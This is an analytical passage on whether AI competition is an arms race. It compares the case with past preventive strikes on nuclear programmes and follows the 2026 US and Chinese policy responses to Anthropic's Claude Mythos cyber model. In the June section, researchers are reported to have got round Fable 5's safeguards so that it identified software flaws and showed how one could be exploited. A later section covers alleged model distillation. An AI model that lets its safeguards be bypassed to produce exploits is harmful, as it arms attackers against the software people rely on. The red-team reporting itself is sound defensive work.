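Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also applies Wallace's definition, under which two rivals are in an arms race only if competition between them makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. In the 2020 budget year, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and described the contest as an "adoption competition", in which the military that makes better use of the technology gains the advantage.

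Recent budgets mostly support him. American military spending fell by 7.5% after inflation in 2025, to $954 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). It fell mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine, and a SIPRI researcher quoted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter (2026) expects the fall to be short-lived. Spending in Asia and Oceania rose by 8.1%.

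The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 looks much more like an arms race. It totalled $1.5 trillion, 42% more than in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). This included $54.6 billion for a group that develops autonomous weapons, up from the $225.9 million it received the year before. But only $1 billion of the group's money was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Much of the administration's defence plan relied on a separate spending bill, and Novelly's *‘A terrible risk’* (2026) reported in June that senior senators doubted the bill would pass. The Senate's draft budget adds $3 billion for the group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. That is still more than ten times the group's 2026 funding, but less than 0.3% of a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion.

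Military budgets no longer capture the whole contest. Scharre wrote in 2021 that most private investment in AI did not go into weapons, so counting it would weaken the case for an arms race. In 2026 the models best at finding ways into computers were commercial products. A company that trains one for its customers also adds to what its government might do in cyberspace, without any increase in the defence budget. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races* (2025) suggests several overlapping competitions, including in cyber warfare, air warfare and nuclear deterrence, which is probably a better description than a single race. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a 2025 article that the research group PEASEC summarises, finds that economic and security motives mix with a desire for status.

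Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object to calling AI competition a race because it has no finish line. The Anglo-German race had none either, so this argument works better against the sporting metaphor than against the term "arms race". Their stronger argument is that rivals can copy advances, so a leader that speeds up may help its rivals catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but rivals now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy.

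They also think that talk of a race can create one, because each government treats the other's investment as a sign of hostility. A collection of essays from Cambridge University makes a similar argument, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. In Richardson's equations, treating investment as hostility would mean larger values of k and l. In the worked example, the rivalry stops being stable once both reach 0.5.

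## What did states do when a rival was about to acquire nuclear weapons?

A state's first nuclear weapon is one of the clearest historical examples of a sudden shift in capability, and rivals have often seen it coming years ahead. That gave them time to consider negotiating, attacking or waiting. But of the 31 countries that gained the ability to build a nuclear bomb between 1939 and 2012, only ten acquired an arsenal.

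### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

In August 1945 the United States was the only nuclear power. That same month Stalin launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

Washington's first response was a proposal, made in early 1946 by a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, for an international authority to run the dangerous parts of atomic energy, from uranium mines to bomb material. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee wanted this body to do research as well as inspections, because a body that only policed others would not know enough to recognise a new threat. The plan relied on openness and cooperation and did not mention punishment.

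Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, kept most of it but added penalties. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, according to *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons.

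The two plans differed most in timing. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after international controls were working, while Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government was asking the other to take an irreversible step and then trust it to follow through, which is the commitment problem again. The Americans would also have kept their knowledge of how to build a bomb, so they could have rearmed first if the agreement had collapsed.

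The UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. A more generous plan might have failed too. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is a late recollection by an interested party, but it is consistent with the fact that the Soviet programme was already ten months old when Baruch first presented the plan.

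Some American officers and public figures wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. An attack would probably not have worked. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% without forcing a surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. An attack also did not seem urgent, because the CIA thought in July 1949 that the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. They tested their first one the following month. Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled out preventive war in June 1950, but some prominent Americans kept calling for strikes during the 1950s, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

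### China, 1960 to 1964

The American response to China's nuclear programme is the best-documented case of a government considering an attack and deciding against it. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security assistant, later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that officials had done a good deal of planning and that Bundy had been at the centre of it.

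One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". The head of his arms control agency remembered him wondering aloud whether an anonymous aircraft could destroy the Chinese facilities.

American intelligence on those facilities was poor. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, but China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou. In 1963 they saw photographs of a heavily guarded complex at Baotou that looked like a French plutonium reactor, and concluded that it was a plutonium reactor. It actually made a uranium compound for enrichment. Officials also thought the Lanzhou plant had about 1,800 compressor stages, far short of the 4,000 needed for weapons-grade uranium, but the plant produced its first satisfactory bomb material in January 1964.

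In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to put pressure on China. It included propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, air raids, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The immediate aim was to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. General Curtis LeMay, a well-known hawk, forwarded the list with the advice that open force was "unrealistic", because nothing would make China keep to a treaty it had been forced to sign. The chiefs thought pressure was much more likely to work with Soviet help.

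Washington asked for Soviet help against China's nuclear programme at least three times. When Bundy raised the issue with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, the ambassador complained about American plans for a shared NATO missile force. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the force in return for Soviet cooperation, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected. In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Premier Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and predicted that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. Bundy tried again in September 1964, and the ambassador told him that Chinese nuclear weapons didn't matter to either of their countries.

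Taiwan was much keener. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed landing commandos at the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down, and said he did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier. Even a successful raid on Baotou would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou running. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

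Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the case against attacking. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. American weapons could reach China, but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, so China would risk destruction if it used a nuclear weapon first. He expected China to gain prestige and perhaps some influence over nervous neighbours, but thought Washington could offset this by reassuring them.

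His second study, in April 1964, examined the attack itself. The one real benefit of an attack would have been to remove India's most pressing reason for building a bomb. India tested one in 1974. But the United States might not know of every important site, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, so an attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years. China could also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

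On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China conduct a nuclear test than launch an unprovoked American attack, and he agreed. They left open the possibility of attacking if war broke out for some other reason, or of acting jointly with Moscow. On 15 October, the day before China's test, the CIA's scientists wrote that a test could come at any time but that they expected it within six to eight months.

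Robert Johnson was right about Chinese caution, and Burr and Richelson think few people would now dispute that an attack would have done far more harm than good. But Robert Johnson's argument may not have decided the matter. The president was running for election as the peace candidate and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam, and it is not certain how much of the analysis he read. No one tested what Beijing might have accepted. The Joint Chiefs had mentioned trade, food aid and membership of international organisations as possible incentives, but the approaches that Burr and Richelson describe all went to Moscow.

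### The Soviet threat to China, 1969

Within five years the Soviet Union was asking the United States much the same question. In March 1969, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Americans gave him no encouragement.

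By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, although it had few ways to deliver one. A Soviet attack could no longer keep China from acquiring nuclear weapons. At best it would have destroyed a small arsenal, and any weapon it missed might have hit a Soviet city. It would also have risked a long land war with the world's most populous country.

Fuhrmann counts this as a case in which the Soviet Union seriously considered an attack, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it intended one. Either way, the threat may have helped bring China to negotiate over the border, which it had been refusing to do. In September Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport, and talks began in October.

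### Osirak, 1981

Iraq was an easier target. It had bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France, and most observers regarded it as the centre of the Iraqi nuclear programme. Iranian aircraft attacked the reactor in September 1980 and did little damage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, could do little to retaliate.

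Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust. The reactor was officially civilian and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting it, but that did not reassure Israel, which had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973.

Whether the raid slowed Iraq down is still disputed. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, say it had an indirect benefit because France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann cite sceptics including the political scientists Dan Reiter and Richard Betts. Betts found no evidence that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb and thought it might have brought one closer. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from Iraqi sources, argues that the reactor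 was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq had no organised weapons programme until the raid persuaded its leaders to start one in secret.

Whether Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have done otherwise. If he was already set on building one, losing the reactor and French help set him back years. If he was undecided, the raid may have persuaded him to build one. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991, which fits both accounts. There is better evidence that the work had become harder to find. American aircraft missed some nuclear facilities in 1991 because the United States did not know where they were, or that they existed.

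Israel repeated the operation in September 2007 against an unfinished reactor at al Kibar in Syria, after first asking the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush later wrote that the bombing would have been easy, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or justification would have caused "severe blowback". But few leaders condemned Israel, and Syria bulldozed what was left of the reactor.

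### Iran, 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested and probably wouldn't work. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have had undiscovered ones, and had the engineers to rebuild. It had also never fought a direct war with Israel, which relied on covert means such as Stuxnet. That changed in 2024, when the two countries twice exchanged direct strikes. That year's fighting also weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah, so Israel had less to fear from attacking Iran.

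Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The Israeli government said that Iran could build a weapon within months, though American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building one. Iran and the United States had held five rounds of talks since April, and a sixth was due two days after the attack began. The two sides were deadlocked over whether Iran should be allowed to enrich uranium at all. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

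President Trump said the Iranian sites had been "obliterated". An early assessment by the Pentagon's own intelligence agency estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and a Pentagon spokesman later said up to two years. All of these estimates came from the United States, one of the attackers. It is well established that the known plants suffered heavy damage, but not what happened to the uranium. Before the attack, the IAEA had counted about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where the material was.

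The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to prevent it from building a nuclear bomb. They evidently did not believe the first attack had settled the matter. The success of the second attack, like that of the first, should be judged by whether anyone can account for the enriched uranium and the people who know how to use it, which photographs of wrecked buildings can't show.

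### What separated attack from restraint?

| Rival's programme | How the shift looked | What an attack could have achieved | Main danger of attacking | Talks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Very large, date badly misjudged | Severe damage, probably no surrender | War in Europe | Baruch Plan | No attack |
| China, 1960–64 | Large to Kennedy, modest to his planners | Four or five years' delay | Retaliation against Taiwan or US bases | Approaches to Moscow | No attack |
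| China, 1969 | Already under way | Loss of a small arsenal | Nuclear reply, long land war | Border talks | Threat, then talks |
| Iraq, 1981 | Existential to Israel, uncertain to others | Loss of the one main site | Condemnation | France supplied the reactor under inspection | Attack |
| Iran, 2025 | Close, by Israel's account | Delay of months to years | Missiles, threat to Gulf shipping | Five rounds on enrichment | Attack |

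The size of the expected shift does not explain these outcomes. The Soviet bomb changed the balance of power more than any other, and no state attacked to stop it. Israel attacked Iraq when one raid could destroy the main site and Iraq could do little to retaliate, and it attacked Iran after Iran had weakened. This fits the bargaining model, in which even a large shift doesn't justify an attack if the attacker's losses would be high enough.

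Five cases, especially famous ones, can't establish a pattern. For a 2010 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps therefore collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They counted a state as having seriously considered an attack if its leaders authorised one that never took place, if it asked another country for help with one, or if a leader or cabinet minister privately advocated one. They then tested statistically which features of the two states made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely.

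States rarely responded by attacking. Fuhrmann counts a little over a dozen times since 1941 that a state attacked nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons, including the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and attacks during the Iran-Iraq War. As of 2012, the only peacetime attacks were Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria.

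The main predictors of an attack on a nuclear programme were a history of violent conflict between the two states and a highly authoritarian government in the state with the programme. Differences in foreign policy also mattered. Every target without nuclear weapons was undemocratic, even though several democracies built a bomb or considered building one. Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants, which Fuhrmann attributes partly to the two countries never having fought a major war.

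Many of the measures of what an attacker stood to lose and how likely it was to succeed were not statistically significant. This doesn't fit well with the bargaining model, or with the Chinese case, where officials discussed little else. This may be because a statistical study has to use rough measures, such as the attacker's military strength, while officials in 1964 were asking whether they had found the right building. The sample also depends on which archives are open. Until 1988 there was no public documentation that Kennedy's government had considered attacking China, and historians know much less about what was said in Moscow and Beijing.

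States also considered attacks that they did not carry out. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa's programme and did not get it. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war with North Korea, but instead offered it reactors for electricity in return for staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement collapsed after some years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

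Sobek, Foster and Robison found that the closer a state came to acquiring nuclear weapons, the more likely other states were to attack it, especially over territory. The risk fell sharply once the state had the weapons, though not below the risk for states that had never tried to get them. This supports the idea that a shift in power is most dangerous just before it is complete.

The starting balance of power also matters. *Unfair fights* (Schub 2017) found that preventive conflict was most likely when a dominant state faced a weak but rising one. Rivals close to parity were not particularly dangerous, although scholars have long thought them the most prone to war. Iraq fits this pattern well, but China in 1964 does not, because the United States was far stronger and did not attack.

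Rachel Whitlark argues that leaders' own beliefs determine whether they even consider using force to stop a rival from getting the bomb, according to a review written for the security-studies forum ISSF and republished by the Carnegie Endowment. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson reacted differently to the same Chinese nuclear programme, which supports her argument. But the review notes some anomalies in her account of Johnson, who did approve an approach to Moscow that could have led to a joint attack. Johnson also had access to a sober analysis that Kennedy probably never saw, so the difference between them may be partly due to the information they had.

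Governments may also have overestimated what a rival would gain. Fuhrmann cites an analysis of more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than states without them. Nuclear weapons are very effective at deterring an attack but seem to be poor tools for extorting concessions. Kennedy feared a rival's influence and intimidation, and the evidence for a large shift is weakest in those areas.

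### How far does the comparison carry over to AI?

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can't be copied. Satellites can photograph the large plants that make these materials. Frontier AI has a partial equivalent in advanced chips, which few factories can produce, and in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A government could find and destroy these, or refuse to sell the chips, much as the United States used trade controls to slow China's nuclear programme after 1964.

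An attacker that destroys enriched uranium forces its rival to make more, but copies of a trained model would probably survive the bombing of a data centre. Losing chips would still slow the training of the next model and limit how many copies the rival could run. The setback would be closer to the four or five years' delay that Robert Johnson expected in China than to the loss of a country's only reactor, and probably much shorter.

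An observer also has less evidence for judging a rival's progress in AI. The Americans misread China's nuclear programme for four years even though they had photographs of the buildings, and a rival would learn even less from photographs of a data centre. A nuclear test at least shows that a state has crossed the threshold. AI has no agreed threshold, so there may be no point after which the danger drops as it did in Sobek and colleagues' data. A state that was behind could keep believing that the decisive advance was just ahead.

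Civilian use also complicated the nuclear cases, because the same reactor can produce electricity or plutonium. Inspection did not convince Israel that Osirak was harmless. Inspectors could at least weigh and seal the reactor fuel, but a commercial AI model has nothing comparable for them to check. An attack on the data centres that run the model would also cut off hospitals, banks and other users, many of them abroad, which would increase the political backlash.

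Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, so they could at least promise to stop them. The US and Chinese governments would have to make that promise about AI on behalf of private companies, whose investors and customers expect new models.

Nuclear programmes also moved slowly enough to give governments time to decide how to respond. China took nearly ten years from Mao's decision to its first test. Robert Johnson spent about half a year on his study of an attack, and the last approach to Moscow came five months after that. Deliberations that slow would outlast the current American lead in AI.

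The two states that matter most in AI both have nuclear weapons, so Osirak is a poor guide to what either would do. Their situation is closer to 1969, when the Soviet Union threatened a nuclear-armed China and ended up negotiating with it.

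## How did governments respond to Claude Mythos in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had already used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. China had no access to the model and no known equivalent. Over the next eight months the US and Chinese governments tightened their controls on AI, and a Chinese security firm announced its own version of Mythos.

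### April: the announcement

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Mythos was also far better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. In Anthropic's own test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts, according to a summary by the website Mostly Serious. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months earlier, in February. No government could have adjusted its policy much in that time, so the shift was sudden.

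Those figures came from a company with a product to sell. But IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) noted that independent evaluations also pointed to significant advances, and AISI's tests showed a large jump.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven American launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The company called the scheme Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free usage, so that defenders could repair their software before anyone else had a similar model. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models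 within 6 to 12 months. It also warned that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them.

The announcement partly avoided a problem Japan faced in 1904, when it could not prove its strength without revealing its plans. For unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that does not reveal them. Once the fix is out, the company can publish the details and anyone can check that they match the code. This suits a company that wants the flaws fixed, but it is much less useful to a government that wants to keep a flaw for an attack, because the government could not prove its claim until the flaw was no longer usable.

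Glasswing was a defensive programme, but Beijing had some reason to doubt that it was purely defensive. Anthropic said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, and that the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

In an early Chinese response to Claude Mythos, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to the model at a closed meeting in Singapore, and they refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a *New York Times* report, says the exchange alarmed the White House National Security Council. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. China could have used Mythos to repair its own software or to break into other people's, and a promise to use it only for repairs would have been hard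 to verify.

### June: Washington restricts an American model

On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary federal scheme to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Mythos probably influenced the order, since Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on the approach for the ten weeks up to the end of June. That work would have begun about two weeks after the April announcement.

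A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. To comply, the company shut both models down for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In a report published by ABC News as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the Associated Press called the controls Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access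 to advanced models.

A report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business is a Glasswing partner, prompted the decision to cut off foreigners. The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration. If so, cutting off foreigners because of this finding denied them very little. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter did not explain its concern, so most of what is publicly known about the decision comes from Anthropic, which objected to it.

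On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) describes them as about 100 businesses and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

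The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. It was unusual because the leading country was restricting its own company to keep a capability out of foreign hands. Such restrictions can also help the rival. Fortune (2026) suggested the order might push foreign users towards models they could download and keep, including those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

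### June: a Chinese answer to Mythos

On 24 June, while the American controls were still in force, the Chinese security company 360 (also known as Qihoo 360) presented a system called Tulongfeng. The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called it "China's version of Mythos". He said such a weapon "cannot be held only by others", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

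Zhou worried most about what he called "one-way transparency", in which American organisations could use Mythos to search Chinese software for flaws while Chinese companies had nothing similar. Glasswing offered China some protection, because repairs to Windows or Linux reach Chinese users too, but it did less for software that only China uses.

Zhou admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind in basic ability, but said China could not wait for them to catch up. Instead, 360 had combined models with its own security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. It had many AI agents work on a target together, which Zhou compared to organising a professional team instead of training one genius hacker.

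The company said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, about 3%. Reuters could not verify this. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that Zhou also named three old flaws in Microsoft products, one unnoticed for ten years, and said Microsoft had acknowledged all three. Microsoft's acknowledgement is better evidence than the total, because Microsoft had no reason to favor a Chinese competitor of its American partners. But the account of it comes from Zhou's own speech, and three flaws show only that the system can find serious problems.

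There were already doubts about 360. A few weeks after the Mythos announcement, it had claimed to have found about 1,000 flaws, some of them at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, analysed those claims. *AI vulnerability scanning*, an article that covers his analysis, concludes that doubts remain.

Counting flaws is a poor way to compare the two systems because the total depends on which software each company searched, how long it searched and what it counted as a flaw. Nobody has published a fair test, which would give both systems the same software and computing budget. Anthropic's strongest evidence for a jump in capability was about working attacks, and Kimi K3 fell far short of the leading models on those in the British and American tests of July. Tulongfeng was not in those tests, but if its underlying models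 were no better than Kimi K3, 360's tools would have had to make up a large difference.

In the same month as Zhou's claim, researchers said that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was as good as Mythos at spotting flaws, according to Mallett. AISI's July estimate of the lag at cyber tasks makes general parity in June unlikely. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5, became available for download in November, five months after Anthropic predicted that rivals would need 6 to 12 months.

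Zhou also announced a scheme called Rock Shield, which gives Chinese infrastructure operators and technology companies early access to 360's tools. He compared it to Glasswing. The first members included makers of Chinese operating systems, processors and business software. *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos* put the number of founding vendors at 20 and quoted Zhou calling Mythos the equivalent of a nuclear weapon for the AI age. Zhou sells security tools, so he gains from describing the threat in alarming terms, but he also sits on China's top political advisory body, and his views were close to those in state media.

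In late June, Xidian University set up a training alliance in which eight universities work with Huawei, Alibaba and the security company QiAnXin. The partners also opened a range for practising cyber attack and defence. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) presents both as reactions to Mythos, but this is less certain than in 360's case. The report is unsigned and quotes nobody from the universities, and an alliance of that size may well have been in preparation before April.

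### August and September: private alarm, public accusations

By August officials in Beijing were worried that the United States might use Mythos and similar models as offensive weapons, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose story is relayed in InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026). The officials also questioned why Anthropic refused China access even for ordinary purposes. But China was reportedly preparing no immediate action against Anthropic or any other American developer, partly because it wanted a friendly atmosphere for President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September.

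Chinese officials were drafting responses in case the United States imposed sanctions. In July, after the release of Kimi K3, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions if Chinese developers were found to have stolen American intellectual property. China's options included imposing its own sanctions or adding American AI companies to a list of restricted entities. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasts these preparations with China's continued public promotion of cheap and open AI.

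On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The companies allegedly used distillation, in which a developer puts large numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The agencies listed the American models that each company had allegedly targeted, and argued that distillation was the core of how these companies built their models. They also described how the companies had routed their requests and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

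China's foreign ministry called the US accusations about distillation unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, but did not answer any of the specific allegations (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry instead argued that distillation is common practice among AI companies and that Washington wanted a monopoly. These two defences are hard to reconcile, since a company that trains on a rival's answers is relying partly on that rival.

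In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a global slowdown in AI development and for cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute questioned what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if Washington was restricting China's computing power at the same time. President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

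The clearest official Chinese statement about Mythos came the next day, when Chen Yixin published an article in the journal of China's internet regulator. Chen is minister of state security and runs the country's main civilian intelligence service. He listed six risks from AI and put cyberattacks second, after threats to political security. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capability that put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that Chen's article gives no example of an attack.

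Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China and did not mention China's own cyber operations. Chen complained about foreign export controls and closed AI systems, so his article was partly an argument about trade. He also called for China to build its system for managing AI risks faster. One day later, the internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which treats loss of control over AI as a core risk but is guidance rather than law. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), a 20 September AFP report carried by Gulf News, also found that the top models' hacking ability was changing how Beijing saw the dangers of AI.

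Chinese users still had access to Anthropic's other models, although China had been refused access to Mythos. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for flaws and found several zero-days in a major security product. Two of its members were apparently undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

### October and November: trade restrictions

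The autumn measures were broader and had less to do with any one model. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted Chinese models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It would exempt technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

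The Chinese draft was in one respect milder than the American order of June, which cut foreigners off from using a model on Anthropic's own servers. The Chinese draft does not restrict that kind of access. China has a commercial reason for this, since its companies are trying to win users abroad.

The United States also ordered its civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. On 20 October China's commerce ministry called this discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also objected to recent American sanctions over the alleged theft of trade secrets, but it urged Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue the two countries had set up.

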